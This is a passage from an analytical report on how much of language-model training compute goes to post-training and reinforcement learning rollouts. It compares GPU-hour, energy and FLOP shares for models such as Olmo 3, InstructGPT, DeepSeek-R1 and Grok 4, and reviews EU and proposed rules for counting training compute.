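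Pre-training used 5.5 trillion tokens, and two mid-training runs and the long-context stage added 0.3 trillion. At 6N FLOPs per token, all these stages together come to 1.1 × 10^24 FLOPs.

| Share for the 32B Think model | GPU-hours | Energy | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, within reinforcement learning | 71% | 88% | 25% |
| Updates, within reinforcement learning | 29% | 12% | 75% |
| Post-training share, with supervised fine-tuning in the base | 8% | 6% | about 0.4% |
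| Post-training share, with supervised fine-tuning in post-training | 9% | 8% | 1% to 2% |

On this run, the common statement that most of the compute goes to sampling is right in two units and probably wrong in the third. The post-training share differs even more, by a factor of roughly 20 between GPU-hours and FLOPs. (Calendar time gives yet another answer. The first release took about 56 days, of which 9 were post-training, or 16%.)

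Utilisation accounts for the difference. In pre-training, each GPU processed 1,960 tokens per second at 41% of its peak arithmetic rate. Each GPU in the reinforcement learning trainer processed about 190 tokens per second (18.7 billion tokens divided by the GPU-hours), or roughly 4% of peak including time spent waiting. Each generator GPU produced about 76 tokens per second. Generating a token takes a third of the FLOPs of training on one, so the generators ran at about 0.5% of peak, or somewhat more if the system discarded many tokens.

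Those generators nevertheless drew almost as much power as GPUs in pre-training. In a separate benchmark of the generation software, Ettinger and colleagues measured 1% of peak arithmetic throughput and 43% of peak memory bandwidth. Generation is memory-bound, and memory traffic also uses energy, so energy use here tracks GPU-hours rather than FLOPs.

Supervised fine-tuning shows the reverse pattern. The two merged runs processed roughly 44 to 90 billion tokens, depending on whether the 45.2 billion that Ettinger and colleagues list covers both runs or one. They used about two to four times the FLOPs of the reinforcement learning stage, in less than a fifth of the GPU-hours. Fine-tuning is therefore the largest post-training stage in FLOPs, but reinforcement learning is the largest in GPU-hours and energy.

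### Which hours belong to the model

These shares depend on which run one counts. The reinforcement learning hours that Morrison and colleagues measured equal about 18 days on 224 GPUs. Ettinger and colleagues report about 5 days of reinforcement learning for the first 32B Think release, and another 21 days of the same run for its successor, Olmo 3.1 Think. Their settings for the first release, 750 steps of 1,024 rollouts, would need an average of 24,000 tokens per rollout to reach 18.7 billion tokens, well above the 14,628 they give elsewhere. So Morrison and colleagues probably measured part of the longer run. Post-training's share of GPU-hours is about 2% with 5 days of reinforcement learning and about 11% with all 26. Both figures count supervised fine-tuning in the base.

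The extra days improved the 32B model's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions. It scored 34.4 before reinforcement learning, 47.6 in the first release and 68.1 in the successor. Within one run, with the recipe fixed, more compute was associated with a larger change in behaviour.

Including development runs changes post-training's share of GPU-hours more than the choice of release does. Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million GPU-hours across the whole project, of which 6.85 million (82%) went to experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings, and 1.49 million went to the final runs. Development used 69% of the GPU-hours in pre-training and more than 90% in every post-training stage. Across both model sizes and all versions, supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning made up 9% of the final runs' GPU-hours but 21% of the project's.

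The line between the two categories depends partly on how runs are counted. For the 32B model's supervised fine-tuning, Ettinger and colleagues trained at four learning rates in parallel, on 256 GPUs each, for 36 hours, then merged two of the resulting models into the final one. The hours the study reports for the final model match the two merged runs, so the other two presumably count as development, even though all four were part of one selection procedure.

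Most development hours did not directly affect the released weights. An abandoned run applies reward to a policy that developers discard. The run can still affect the release indirectly, because developers use its results to choose reward functions and settings. A GPU-hour total does not distinguish failed runs that informed these choices from crashed jobs.

Morrison and colleagues list a further 4.9 million GPU-hours separately from the 8.34 million because they ran on a supercomputer with slower AMD processors. These hours were used to generate post-training data, including rollouts for filtering the reinforcement learning prompts. For the 7B model, the filter used eight rollouts per prompt and dropped any prompt that the model solved more than 62.5% of the time. The reinforcement learning total does not include these rollouts, although they affected what the model learned by determining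 which problems the reward applied to.

### Faster software

The first reinforcement learning run for the 7B Think model took about 15 days. Ettinger and colleagues later repeated it with improved software and reached similar performance in 6 days. On the 72 GPUs they list, 15 days come to 25,920 GPU-hours. The energy study reports 9,760 GPU-hours for the same model, which fits the faster run. Post-training therefore accounts for about 10% of the 7B model's GPU-hours with the old software and 4% with the new.

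(The two papers disagree about how those hours divide. Morrison and colleagues give 4,880 to the generator and 4,880 to the trainer, whereas 7 nodes against 2 would give generation 78%. Neither paper explains the discrepancy, so the 32B figures are the safer ones to use for the split.)

Most of the improvement came from keeping the generators busy. In a simple system, each machine waits for the longest rollout in a batch to finish before starting the next batch. Rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens with a limit of 32,768, so this would waste up to 54% of the generation capacity, enough to more than double the GPU-hours needed for the same tokens. Continuous batching starts a new rollout whenever one ends. In the benchmark, it raised the speed of an eight-GPU node from 881 to 975 tokens per second, and better handling of parallel tasks on the processor side raised it to 1,358.

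The largest increase in throughput, to 2,949 tokens per second, came from updating the generators' weights without stopping unfinished rollouts. This is the only one of the three changes that affects the training data, and the effect is slight: different versions of the policy generate different parts of the same rollout. Ettinger and colleagues report no loss of accuracy from it. None of the three changes alters the number of FLOPs for a given set of tokens, so the rollouts' share of FLOPs would have stayed the same while their share of GPU-hours fell.

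### Shares of step time in other systems

Olmo 3 is one project with unusually long rollouts. The survey by Gholipour and colleagues collects measurements from synchronous systems, in which training waits until the required rollouts are finished. In earlier studies, generation took roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of the time of a training step. Over the first 60 steps of the survey's own runs, it took only 49% of the time on prompts from a production service, and 58% on a version with longer reasoning.

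In a synchronous system where all the GPUs alternate between generation and training, each phase's share of step time is also its share of GPU-hours. This doesn't hold in an asynchronous system, where the phases overlap. In the representative Olmo 3 run, generation lasted the full 1,000 seconds of each step, and training ran during 125 of them. Generation therefore took up 100% of the step time but 71% of the GPU-hours, based on the 32B model's node counts.

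The survey's 49% is the only figure here below half. Short answers finish quickly and vary less in length, so generation takes a smaller share of the run. The claim that sampling takes most of the GPU-hours is well supported for reasoning models, but less so for models that give short replies.

### A run at larger scale

The Olmo 3 shares are also weak evidence about developers who use far more compute for reinforcement learning. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes four weeks of asynchronous reinforcement learning for Beam, an open-weight model from Reflection, on 10,500 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, with over 100 million rollouts. If every GPU was in use for the full four weeks, that is 7.1 million GPU-hours, or about four GPU-minutes per rollout. This total combines the GPUs used for generation and training without separating them.

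Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters per token and was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, which takes 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. Assuming 21% utilisation, or about 1.7 × 10^18 FLOPs per GPU-hour, pre-training would need roughly 2 million GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning may therefore have taken up to 78% of the two stages' combined GPU-hours, compared with 8% for all of post-training on Olmo 3. At the assumed utilisation, Beam's figure is an upper limit because some GPUs probably joined late, failed or did other work.

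Whether reinforcement learning or pre-training took more FLOPs depends on how long the rollouts were. If the trainer used all of them, 100 million rollouts of 20,000 tokens each would take about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOPs, or 10% of the two stages' total. The rollouts would have to average nearly 180,000 tokens for reinforcement learning to match pre-training. That is long even for coding agents, so reinforcement learning was quite possibly the larger stage of Beam's training by GPU-hours but the smaller one by FLOPs.

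### A changed policy for 40 seconds of GPU time

All of these runs spent GPU-hours on rollouts and updates to produce their final policy. In *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026) made a new policy from two saved versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model whose training run had already finished. One version had higher accuracy (step 3,600) and the other gave shorter answers (step 2,600). For each, they calculated how reinforcement learning had changed the weights from their starting values, then combined the dominant part of the first change with the remainder of the second. This takes about 40 seconds on one RTX A6000, a workstation GPU, and needs no new rollouts or gradients.

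The merged model's average accuracy on nine maths benchmarks was 55.3%, against 53.3% for the more accurate of its two sources, and its answers were 5% shorter. On the AIME 2024 competition problems it scored 54.2%, against 50.8% for the best of the 19 saved versions tested. The average gain across the nine benchmarks is better evidence than the AIME result, because the AIME gap is only four more correct answers out of 120 and scores varied by several points between rounds of testing.

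The method's main setting was chosen using maths models. The test on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo coding model is fairer because the setting was fixed beforehand. The merged model scored 83.7% on one coding benchmark, against 82.0% and 82.8% for the two models it was made from. On the other benchmark, it only matched the better of the two.

The effect is modest and depends on the original run, because the reward had already shaped both sets of weight changes. Even so, the merged policy answers differently from its more accurate source, although the GPU time used to produce them differs by less than a minute, excluding testing.

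## Post-training shares that developers and analysts have published

The Allen Institute published GPU-hours, energy and token counts for Olmo 3, so readers can work out its post-training share in any unit. Other developers usually publish one number or show a chart at a launch event, and analysts estimate the rest. Developers often leave out the unit, and even fewer say whether the number includes rollouts.

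### InstructGPT's 60 petaflop/s-days

InstructGPT dates from 2022, when reinforcement learning was a small addition to pre-training, but its appendix gives enough settings to recompute the published figure. For the 175-billion-parameter models, Ouyang and colleagues report 4.9 petaflop/s-days for supervised fine-tuning and 60 for the reinforcement learning version, which they call PPO-ptx. Pre-training the underlying model, GPT-3, took 3,640. A petaflop/s-day is the arithmetic a machine does in a day at 10^15 FLOPs per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOPs. The reinforcement learning stage therefore used 60 of about 3,700 petaflop/s-days, or 1.6% of the total.

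The "ptx" stands for a mixture of pre-training text. Plain PPO lowered the model's scores on several public benchmarks, including reading comprehension and translation, so the team added ordinary next-token training to every PPO update. The appendix gives 256,000 rollouts, eight pre-training examples for each rollout, and a context of about 2,000 tokens. It doesn't explain how OpenAI arrived at 60, so what follows is a reconstruction, which assumes that every example fills a context of 2,048 tokens:

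pre-training text: 8 × 256,000 × 2,048 × 6 × 175 × 10^9 ≈ 4.4 × 10^21 FLOPs, or 51 petaflop/s-days

updates on rollouts: 256,000 × 2,048 × 6 × 175 × 10^9 ≈ 5.5 × 10^20 FLOPs, or 6.4 petaflop/s-days

The two lines above add up to about 57. Generating the rollouts, at 2N FLOPs per token, adds 2.1, for a total of 59.5, which rounds to the published 60. This match doesn't prove that OpenAI counted generation, because the total depends on what "256k" means. If it means 262,144, as it often does in computing, the total is 58.7 without generation and 60.9 with it. Either way, about 85% of the 60 went to predicting the next token of existing text, which doesn't involve the reward.

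Even the 6.4 figure is probably too high. Prompts in the PPO dataset averaged 166 tokens and the team capped answers at about 1,000, so the average rollout couldn't have been much longer than 1,170 tokens. The supervised figure also looks too high. Sixteen passes over 12,725 demonstrations come to 4.9 petaflop/s-days if each one takes up 2,000 tokens, but prompt and demonstration together averaged roughly 450, which would give 1.1. OpenAI seems to have counted a full context for every example, even when the text was shorter. At realistic lengths, generating all of InstructGPT's rollouts took at most 1.2 petaflop/s-days, or 2% of the published figure.

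Most of the 60 petaflop/s-days went to the pre-training text, which Ouyang and colleagues found didn't change labelers' preferences much. Adding the text did recover most of the lost benchmark performance, which a stronger KL penalty had failed to do without a significant loss of reward. The researchers also multiplied the gradients from that text by 27.8 to set their weight relative to the reward's gradients, which takes almost no compute.

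The mixture also explains why analysts disagree about InstructGPT. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts supervised fine-tuning at about 0.1% of pre-training compute, which agrees with OpenAI's 4.9 petaflop/s-days. But it puts the reward-model and reinforcement learning stage at about 0.2%, an eighth of OpenAI's figure. Updates on 256,000 full-length rollouts come to 0.18% of pre-training compute, so the lower figure probably leaves out the pre-training text. Both figures are defensible, since OpenAI's covers the whole job that produced the model and the lower one covers only the part that used the reward.

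The same analysis estimates that training the reward model took 2.4 × 10^18 FLOPs, based on 33,000 prompts at 2,048 tokens each. The true figure is probably four to nine times as high, because the reward model had to process all four to nine ranked answers to each prompt. Even the top of that range, about 2 × 10^19 FLOPs, would be under 0.01% of GPT-3's pre-training compute.

Adding 4.9 to 60 petaflop/s-days isn't quite right either, because the PPO-ptx policy started from a different supervised model than the one that took 4.9. Its starting model was trained for two passes over the demonstrations instead of sixteen, with some pre-training text mixed in. Those two passes would take well under one petaflop/s-day.

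The post-training share for the largest InstructGPT model doesn't carry over to smaller ones. OpenAI used the same 6-billion-parameter reward model, a value model of the same size and the same number of rollouts for every policy. For the 1.3-billion-parameter policy, the reward and value models are each more than four times its size. Counting all the forward passes and full contexts, post-training takes about 3.0% of the 1.3-billion-parameter model's total compute, compared with 1.7% for the 175-billion-parameter model. The mixed-in pretraining text accounts for 45% of the smaller model's post-training compute, compared with about 80% for the larger model. Training the value model takes 26%, and generation is still only about 2%. Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which has over a hundred times as many parameters.

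### How Epoch AI fills in the gaps

When a developer publishes less than OpenAI did in 2022, people often cite an estimate by Epoch AI, which keeps a database of notable models. Epoch AI records one total for training compute, which includes the pre-training of any base model, and lists fine-tuning compute in a separate column. A stage counts as fine-tuning if its developers call it that, or if it is clearly a distinct phase that starts from a pre-trained model. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning would both count, while mid-training might or might not.

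Epoch AI prefers to count operations, using the formula 6 × parameters × examples × passes. For reinforcement learning, this formula covers only the updates, so an analyst who applies it only to the trained tokens leaves out generation. Epoch AI's description of the method doesn't mention rollouts or scoring, so whoever makes each model's entry decides how to treat them.

The second method multiplies chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation, typically 30% to 50%, a range taken from large pre-training runs. Applying that range to the reinforcement learning hours of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model would give at least 10^23 FLOPs, more than 20 times the count from tokens. The token method tends to undercount reinforcement learning, while the chip-hour method can greatly overcount it. A post-training share that uses one method for pre-training and the other for post-training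 could therefore be too high or too low.

For models with few published details, Epoch AI can also estimate training compute from benchmark scores, by comparing them with models that have similar scores and known compute. This method is less reliable for reasoning models, because reinforcement learning can raise scores a lot with little compute. The estimate would then be too high, since the gain came from a good post-training recipe rather than a larger training run. Epoch AI suggests comparing only models of similar algorithmic efficiency, which helps if there are enough reasoning models with known compute.

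Each entry has a confidence level. The 90% range is a factor of 3 in either direction for "confident", 10 for "likely" and about 31 for "speculative". These ranges are wide for a total and wider for a share. Suppose an analyst estimates post-training compute at a ninth of pre-training compute, a 10% share of the total, and the pre-training figure is exact. If the post-training figure could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, the true share is between 4% and 25%. With a factor of 10, it is between 1% and 53%.

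In a 2025 newsletter written with Google DeepMind staff, Epoch AI describes its training compute total as an unweighted sum of pre-training and post-training that excludes uses such as generating synthetic data. For Microsoft's phi-4, Epoch AI puts the compute used to generate synthetic data at about 25% of the pre-training compute budget, which it calls an extreme case.

That exclusion covers work that closely resembles reinforcement learning. A developer may have a model write many answers, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on them. This is nearly the same as generating and scoring rollouts, but it is called synthetic data. If two developers did almost the same sampling, only the one who called it reinforcement learning would have a reason to report it.

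### DeepSeek-R1 and a fifth that was too high

The best-known estimate for a reasoning model is that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took a fifth as much compute as pre-training its base model. Epoch AI gives this figure in the same newsletter, as an example of a large improvement from relatively little compute. By this estimate, reinforcement learning used about 17% of the two stages' combined compute, so the common shorthand of "20%" slightly overstates its share.

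The estimate doesn't match DeepSeek's published figures. The version of *DeepSeek-R1* published in *Nature* in September 2025 lists 101,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself. DeepSeek's technical report on the base model, DeepSeek-V3, gives 2.66 million hours on the same type of chip for pre-training and another 119,000 for extending the model's context. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning therefore took 3.5% of the total GPU-hours for pre-training, context extension and R1-Zero.

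The 101,000 GPU-hour job is unlikely to have used a fifth as many FLOPs as pretraining. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. To perform a fifth of that in 101,000 GPU-hours, each chip would have to sustain 1.8 × 10^15 FLOPs per second. That is nearly twice the chip's peak at 16-bit precision and over 90% of its peak at 8-bit, and the job spends much of its time on memory-bound generation, which runs well below peak.

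R1-Zero's published settings also suggest that the estimate of a fifth was probably several times too high, even on generous assumptions. The model trained for 10,400 steps with 512 rollouts per step, and rollouts were limited to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. If every rollout had reached the limit, the total would be 2.1 × 10^11 tokens. At 10N FLOPs per token, which covers generation, a reference model and the update, that comes to 7.8 × 10^22 FLOPs, or 2.4% of pre-training compute. Attention would double or triple that figure at such lengths, but most rollouts stopped far short of the limit.

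DeepSeek's post-training share also depends on what is counted. The developers used R1-Zero's answers to help build R1's first fine-tuning data, but they didn't start R1 from R1-Zero's weights. Post-training took 147,000 GPU-hours, or 5.0% of the total, if R1-Zero counts as part of R1's training; R1's share falls to 1.6% if R1-Zero counts as an earlier experiment. GPU-hours for whole runs include rollouts and any reward model that ran on the same cluster, but the 147,000 excludes preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

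At DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, 147,000 GPU-hours cost $294,000. News reports often gave that sum as the cost of training R1, but it excludes the base model, which cost over $5 million at the same price.

In its December 2025 paper on DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the cost of pre-training, or more than 9% of the two combined. "Cost" suggests GPU-hours or money, though the paper doesn't define it. DeepSeek trained several specialist models with reinforcement learning and then used their output to train the final one, but the sentence about the budget doesn't specify whether it includes the specialists' rollouts. If the figure is in GPU-hours, and GPU-hours and FLOPs differ by a factor of 20 as they do for Olmo 3, reinforcement learning might have taken only 0.5% of the FLOPs. If the figure is in FLOPs, the same factor would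 give 67% of the GPU-hours. DeepSeek's actual gap is unknown and may be narrower, since Olmo 3's developers put little effort into making their trainer fast.

### o1, GPT-5 and Grok 4

OpenAI stopped publishing compute figures like those it gave for InstructGPT, so the available figures for its reasoning models are guesses. Epoch AI estimates that the reasoning training of o1-high, OpenAI's first reasoning model at its highest effort setting, probably took less than 10% of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o. This assumes that GPT-4o was the base model, which Epoch AI calls a best guess.

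o1-high scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. On the hardest problems in a standard mathematics benchmark the scores were 95% and 50%. Epoch AI argues that the same compute spent on more pre-training would have changed almost nothing. That seems right as far as it goes, but o1-high also writes much more before it answers, and no training total includes the compute for those longer answers. Some of the gap belongs to the extra thinking at test time, although training is what made the thinking useful.

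The newsletter also reports that reasoning-training compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, compared with four- or fivefold a year for pre-training, and could soon make up most of the total. This rate does not give a useful estimate for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 without a compute split. Eight months of such growth after o1 would multiply reasoning-training compute by about 40 to 460. If o1's reinforcement learning took 1% to 10% of pre-training compute and pre-training compute stayed the same, reinforcement learning would make up between 28% and 98% of GPT-5's total. The growth rate also comes from a period when reinforcement learning runs were small, and tenfold increases become much harder once a run takes up a large part of a developer's chips.

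Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less total training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model. A model can therefore have a higher post-training share while using less compute in total.

xAI made the boldest public statement. When it launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed a chart in which reinforcement learning took as much compute as pre-training, a share of 50%. The company described running reinforcement learning at pre-training scale on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, which sounds like GPU time, but gave no unit for the chart.

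The unit matters more for Grok 4 than for any other model in this group. If Olmo 3's factor of 20 applies, equal GPU-hours for the two stages would mean that reinforcement learning accounted for about 5% of the FLOPs, while equal FLOPs would mean that it took about 95% of the GPU-hours. The second reading is hard to believe, because pre-training would then have taken only a small part of xAI's GPU time. Equal GPU-hours is the more natural reading, and it makes Grok 4 weak evidence that post-training had caught up with pre-training in FLOPs by mid-2025. It is also unclear whether the chart counts the compute used by the judges and tools that scored the answers.

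Number formats also affect the gap between the two units, though by less. Chips of this generation do about twice as many 8-bit operations per second as 16-bit ones, but Epoch AI counts each operation as one FLOP. Pre-training at 8 bits and running reinforcement learning at 16 would therefore widen the gap by up to another factor of two, with no change in what the model learns.

### Claude's totals

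Anthropic's figures from December 2026 are the most recent, and they cover total training compute. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train and that public estimates had typically been too high. Kaplan also published the company's record of pre-training loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning.

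The pseudonymous LessWrong user backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, reports that the 10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning, and links to a clarification on X by Sam McCandlish of Anthropic. Post-training is therefore in the total, but it remains unclear whether Anthropic counts only the gradient updates, the updates and rollouts, or everything including judge models.

Leaving out rollouts could make a large difference to the total. Suppose a model's counted total is 10^26 FLOPs, half of it in reinforcement learning updates, and the count excludes rollouts. If the trainer used every generated token once, the missing rollouts would add 1.7 × 10^25 FLOPs. If it used a third of the tokens, they would add 5 × 10^25, and if it used a tenth, 1.7 × 10^26, which is more than the whole counted total. The published sentence is compatible with either including or excluding rollouts,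 though nothing suggests that Anthropic left them out, and a total that includes reinforcement learning would most naturally include generation.

The post-training share can't be calculated from the total. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOPs could have used 5% or 60% of them in post-training. The share can't be inferred from the loss curve either. As Kaplan notes, pre-training loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, so two models with the same loss could have had very different amounts of it.

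The sentence also covers only "most" of the year's models, and the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to backslashN that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. Nesov had earlier guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOPs for the initial training of the Claude Opus 4 models, and after the announcement roughly halved the hardware in that guess. The revision reflects a different assumption about number formats, lower utilisation when the models serve users, and fewer training tokens per parameter. If a careful outsider can be off by that much on the total, outside estimates of how the total divides deserve even less trust.

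Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how compute is allocated across the whole company, rather than in the training of any one model. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data so that they can monitor such measurements. They could then check which counting rule was used for a published total, which no outsider can do now.

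The table lists the published figures beside the values they could take under other ways of counting compute. Percentages are shares of combined pre-training and post-training compute. Conversions between FLOPs and GPU-hours for o1-high, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4 use Olmo 3's factor of 20, which may be too large for other developers.

| Model | Published figure | Unit | Rollouts and scoring counted? | Share under other choices |
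|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 175B | 60 against 3,640 (1.6%) | FLOPs, in petaflop/s-days | Unclear, but rollouts are about 2 of the 60 at most | 0.2% without the mixed-in pre-training text, 1.7% with every forward pass |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero, outside estimate | A fifth of pre-training (17%) | FLOPs | Not stated | 3.5% in GPU-hours; about 2% in FLOPs with every rollout at its length limit, before attention |
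| DeepSeek-R1, developer's disclosure | 147,000 GPU-hours (5.0%) | GPU-hours | Rollouts yes, scoring at least in part | 1.6% without R1-Zero |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Over 10% of pre-training (over 9%) | "Cost", undefined | Not stated | Over 0.5% in FLOPs if the figure is in GPU-hours; over 67% in GPU-hours if it is in FLOPs |
| o1-high, outside estimate | Under 10% of pre-training (under 9%) | FLOPs | Not stated | Under 67% in GPU-hours |
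| Grok 4 | Equal to pre-training (50%) | None given | Not stated | 5% in FLOPs if the figure is in GPU-hours; 95% in GPU-hours if it is in FLOPs |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Total under 10^26, no share | FLOPs | Reinforcement learning yes, rollouts and scoring not stated | Any share is possible |

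## What official and proposed counting rules include

A developer that announces a compute total can decide for itself whether to include rollouts. Regulators have to specify whether rollouts count, because some laws now impose duties on developers whose models took more than a set number of FLOPs to train. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) has the most detailed official rules, which explain how companies should count compute under the EU's AI Act.

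The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission bases its enforcement on them and has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026, according to its web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. In practice, the AI Office, which oversees these models for the Commission, has mostly held technical discussions with companies, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

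The July 2025 text of the guidelines still seems to be current. A law firm's update, Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), dates them to 28 April 2026 in one place and 18 July 2026 in another, but this is more likely a mistake than a sign of a new edition. The second date is exactly a year after the original, the update describes the same main criterion, and the Commission's page doesn't mention a revision.

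### Two meanings of training compute

The rules apply to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. As a working test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOPs to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOPs is among the most advanced and poses "systemic risk". Its developer must then assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

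For an ordinary general-purpose model, "training compute" is the compute "directly contributing to parameter updates in the model". For a model with systemic risk, or when determining whether a model has systemic risk, it is the cumulative compute, which as a general rule covers everything that contributed to the model's capabilities. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOPs on updates, mostly in pre-training, and 2 × 10^24 on generating rollouts. The updates alone are below the 10^25 threshold, but the test for systemic risk uses the cumulative total of 1.1 × 10^25, so the model is presumed to have systemic risk.

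Cumulative compute includes the compute used to generate synthetic data (data that a model produces), unless that data is public. Generating data that the developer later discards also counts. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. All 100 count, because the developer needed them to get the 10. Rollouts fit this description, although the annex doesn't mention them. An April 2025 draft, the European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), named reinforcement learning from human feedback among the activities to count. The final version relies on the general rule because the Commission decided that methods vary and change too much to list completely.

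The annex also lets developers leave out the compute used for evaluations, because these only diagnose the model, and for failed experiments, because these improve it only through what people learn from them. Developers may also leave out recomputed activations, the training of a parent model whose outputs the new model imitates, and the generation of public synthetic data, which may be impossible to tell apart from other public data.

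Another exclusion covers training auxiliary models, such as reward models and value functions, with no mention of running them. Under the general rule, running a reward model on rollouts probably counts, since its scores determine what the policy learns. The exclusion can still remove a lot of compute from the count for PPO, where the value model trains alongside the policy on every rollout. With four equal-sized models and one training pass, training the value model takes 6N of the 22N FLOPs per token, or 27%.

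### A formula without rollouts

To estimate the total, the Commission suggests the formula

C ≈ 6PD

The Commission's formula is the 6ND rule with P in place of N. It covers only the tokens in gradient updates and leaves out rollouts and scoring. The Commission offers it as an approximation for some dense models, not a definition. A developer who must report cumulative compute therefore needs to add 2P for every generated token.

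The Commission accepts an error of up to 30% of the reported figure, so an estimate that leaves out rollouts may still meet its standards. If the trainer uses a third of the generated tokens, generation takes as many FLOPs as the updates, and the missing rollouts stay within the margin until the reinforcement learning updates reach 43% of pre-training compute. However, the Commission allows the margin for honest uncertainty, and it expects developers to use their best judgement and document their assumptions.

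Developers may instead estimate compute from GPU time, peak speed and utilisation, as Epoch AI sometimes does. This estimate includes rollouts if the developer counts the GPUs that generated them. The Commission's worked examples assume 50% utilisation, which would greatly overcount the compute of a run like Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. Erben and colleagues also point out that this method can't separate one technique's FLOPs from another's.

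Under the final guidelines, developers have to estimate cumulative compute before pre-training starts, so they need to predict how many rollouts they will generate months later. In the April draft, the Commission asked only for an initial estimate of pre-training compute, because pre-training still made up the vast majority of the total.

### Narrower and wider proposals

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, published the brief *Measuring Training Compute* in May 2024. The Forum recommends leaving out recomputed activations, which save memory without making the model more capable, and discarded versions of a model, because the final model doesn't explicitly include information from them. It also accepts approximations that change the total by less than 5%. The brief doesn't address rollouts, synthetic data or reward models.

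Erben and colleagues, in their study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, start from almost the same words as the Commission's first definition: compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. But they interpret those words more broadly. They count an operation if it changes the final model's weights, or if it creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Fresh rollouts and AlphaGo Zero's search meet the second condition. Running a frozen scoring model also counts, but training it doesn't. They reason that a developer can reuse a standard dataset for any model, whereas data tailored to one model's current abilities is much less useful for another.

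Erben and colleagues' main example shows that it is hard to separate inference that should be counted from reusable data. The Allen Institute trained Tülu 405B with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) on pairs of answers. Some answers came from other models and some from Tülu's own starting version, and a separate model rated them. Erben and colleagues count the updates and the reference model's passes, about 5 × 10^20 FLOPs for 150 million tokens. They treat the answers and ratings as reusable data and leave out the compute that produced them, even though elsewhere they would count inference by frozen preference models.

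The two positions are compatible if whether rating counts depends on when it happens. A developer can save a set of rated answers and train another model on it, but in reinforcement learning the scores apply to rollouts from a policy that changes at every step. Under this rule, the compute used by the same judge to rate the same number of answers could count in one method and not in the other.

Tülu's DPO stage raised the model's average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2 using about 0.001% of its training compute. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that small stages like this can matter for risk. They would still let developers skip detailed records for operations that together use less than 20% of total compute, unless the regulator asks for those records. Olmo 3's entire post-training used 1% to 2% of its FLOPs, so none of it would need to be itemised unless the regulator asked.

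*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes the widest rule. It would count all the compute a developer uses on a project, including teacher models, data preparation and abandoned branches, and would require an itemised report that outsiders can audit. It cites the example of DeepSeek-V3, for which DeepSeek reported direct costs of under $6 million. The model had learned partly from DeepSeek-R1, but the figure excluded the cost of training R1. The Commission's exclusion for parent models would allow the same omission.

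Casper and colleagues exempt open resources that a developer gets free from others. They suggest still counting resources that the same developer released recently, for instance in the previous six months, so that a developer can't remove a half-finished model from the count by publishing it. The Commission's exemption for public synthetic data has no such safeguard. Read literally, it would let a developer publish its rollouts and leave out the compute that generated them.

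The case for narrower rules is mostly practical. Erben and colleagues note that developers often can't find out how much compute went into someone else's model, and can't reliably attribute part of it to the data that model produced. Tracking every small operation also takes developers and regulators time. Casper and colleagues reply that accountants routinely work with documented estimates, and that narrow rules encourage developers to move compute into exempt categories.

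The practical objection is weak for rollouts, because a developer knows how many tokens its own system generated and how large its own reward model is. The objection is stronger when the developer rents a judge model from another company, because the developer may not know that model's size.

The proposals also differ on discarded training runs. Olmo 3's developers did four fine-tuning runs in parallel and merged two of them. The Commission counts the two merged runs, because their weights are in the final model, and would probably let a developer leave out the other two as experiments. Casper and colleagues would count all four.

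The proposals also disagree about safety training. Casper and colleagues would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions because safety training can also improve capabilities. A reinforcement learning run that teaches a model to refuse could therefore count in full or not at all depending on the rule, regardless of how much it changed the model's policy.

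### California and New York

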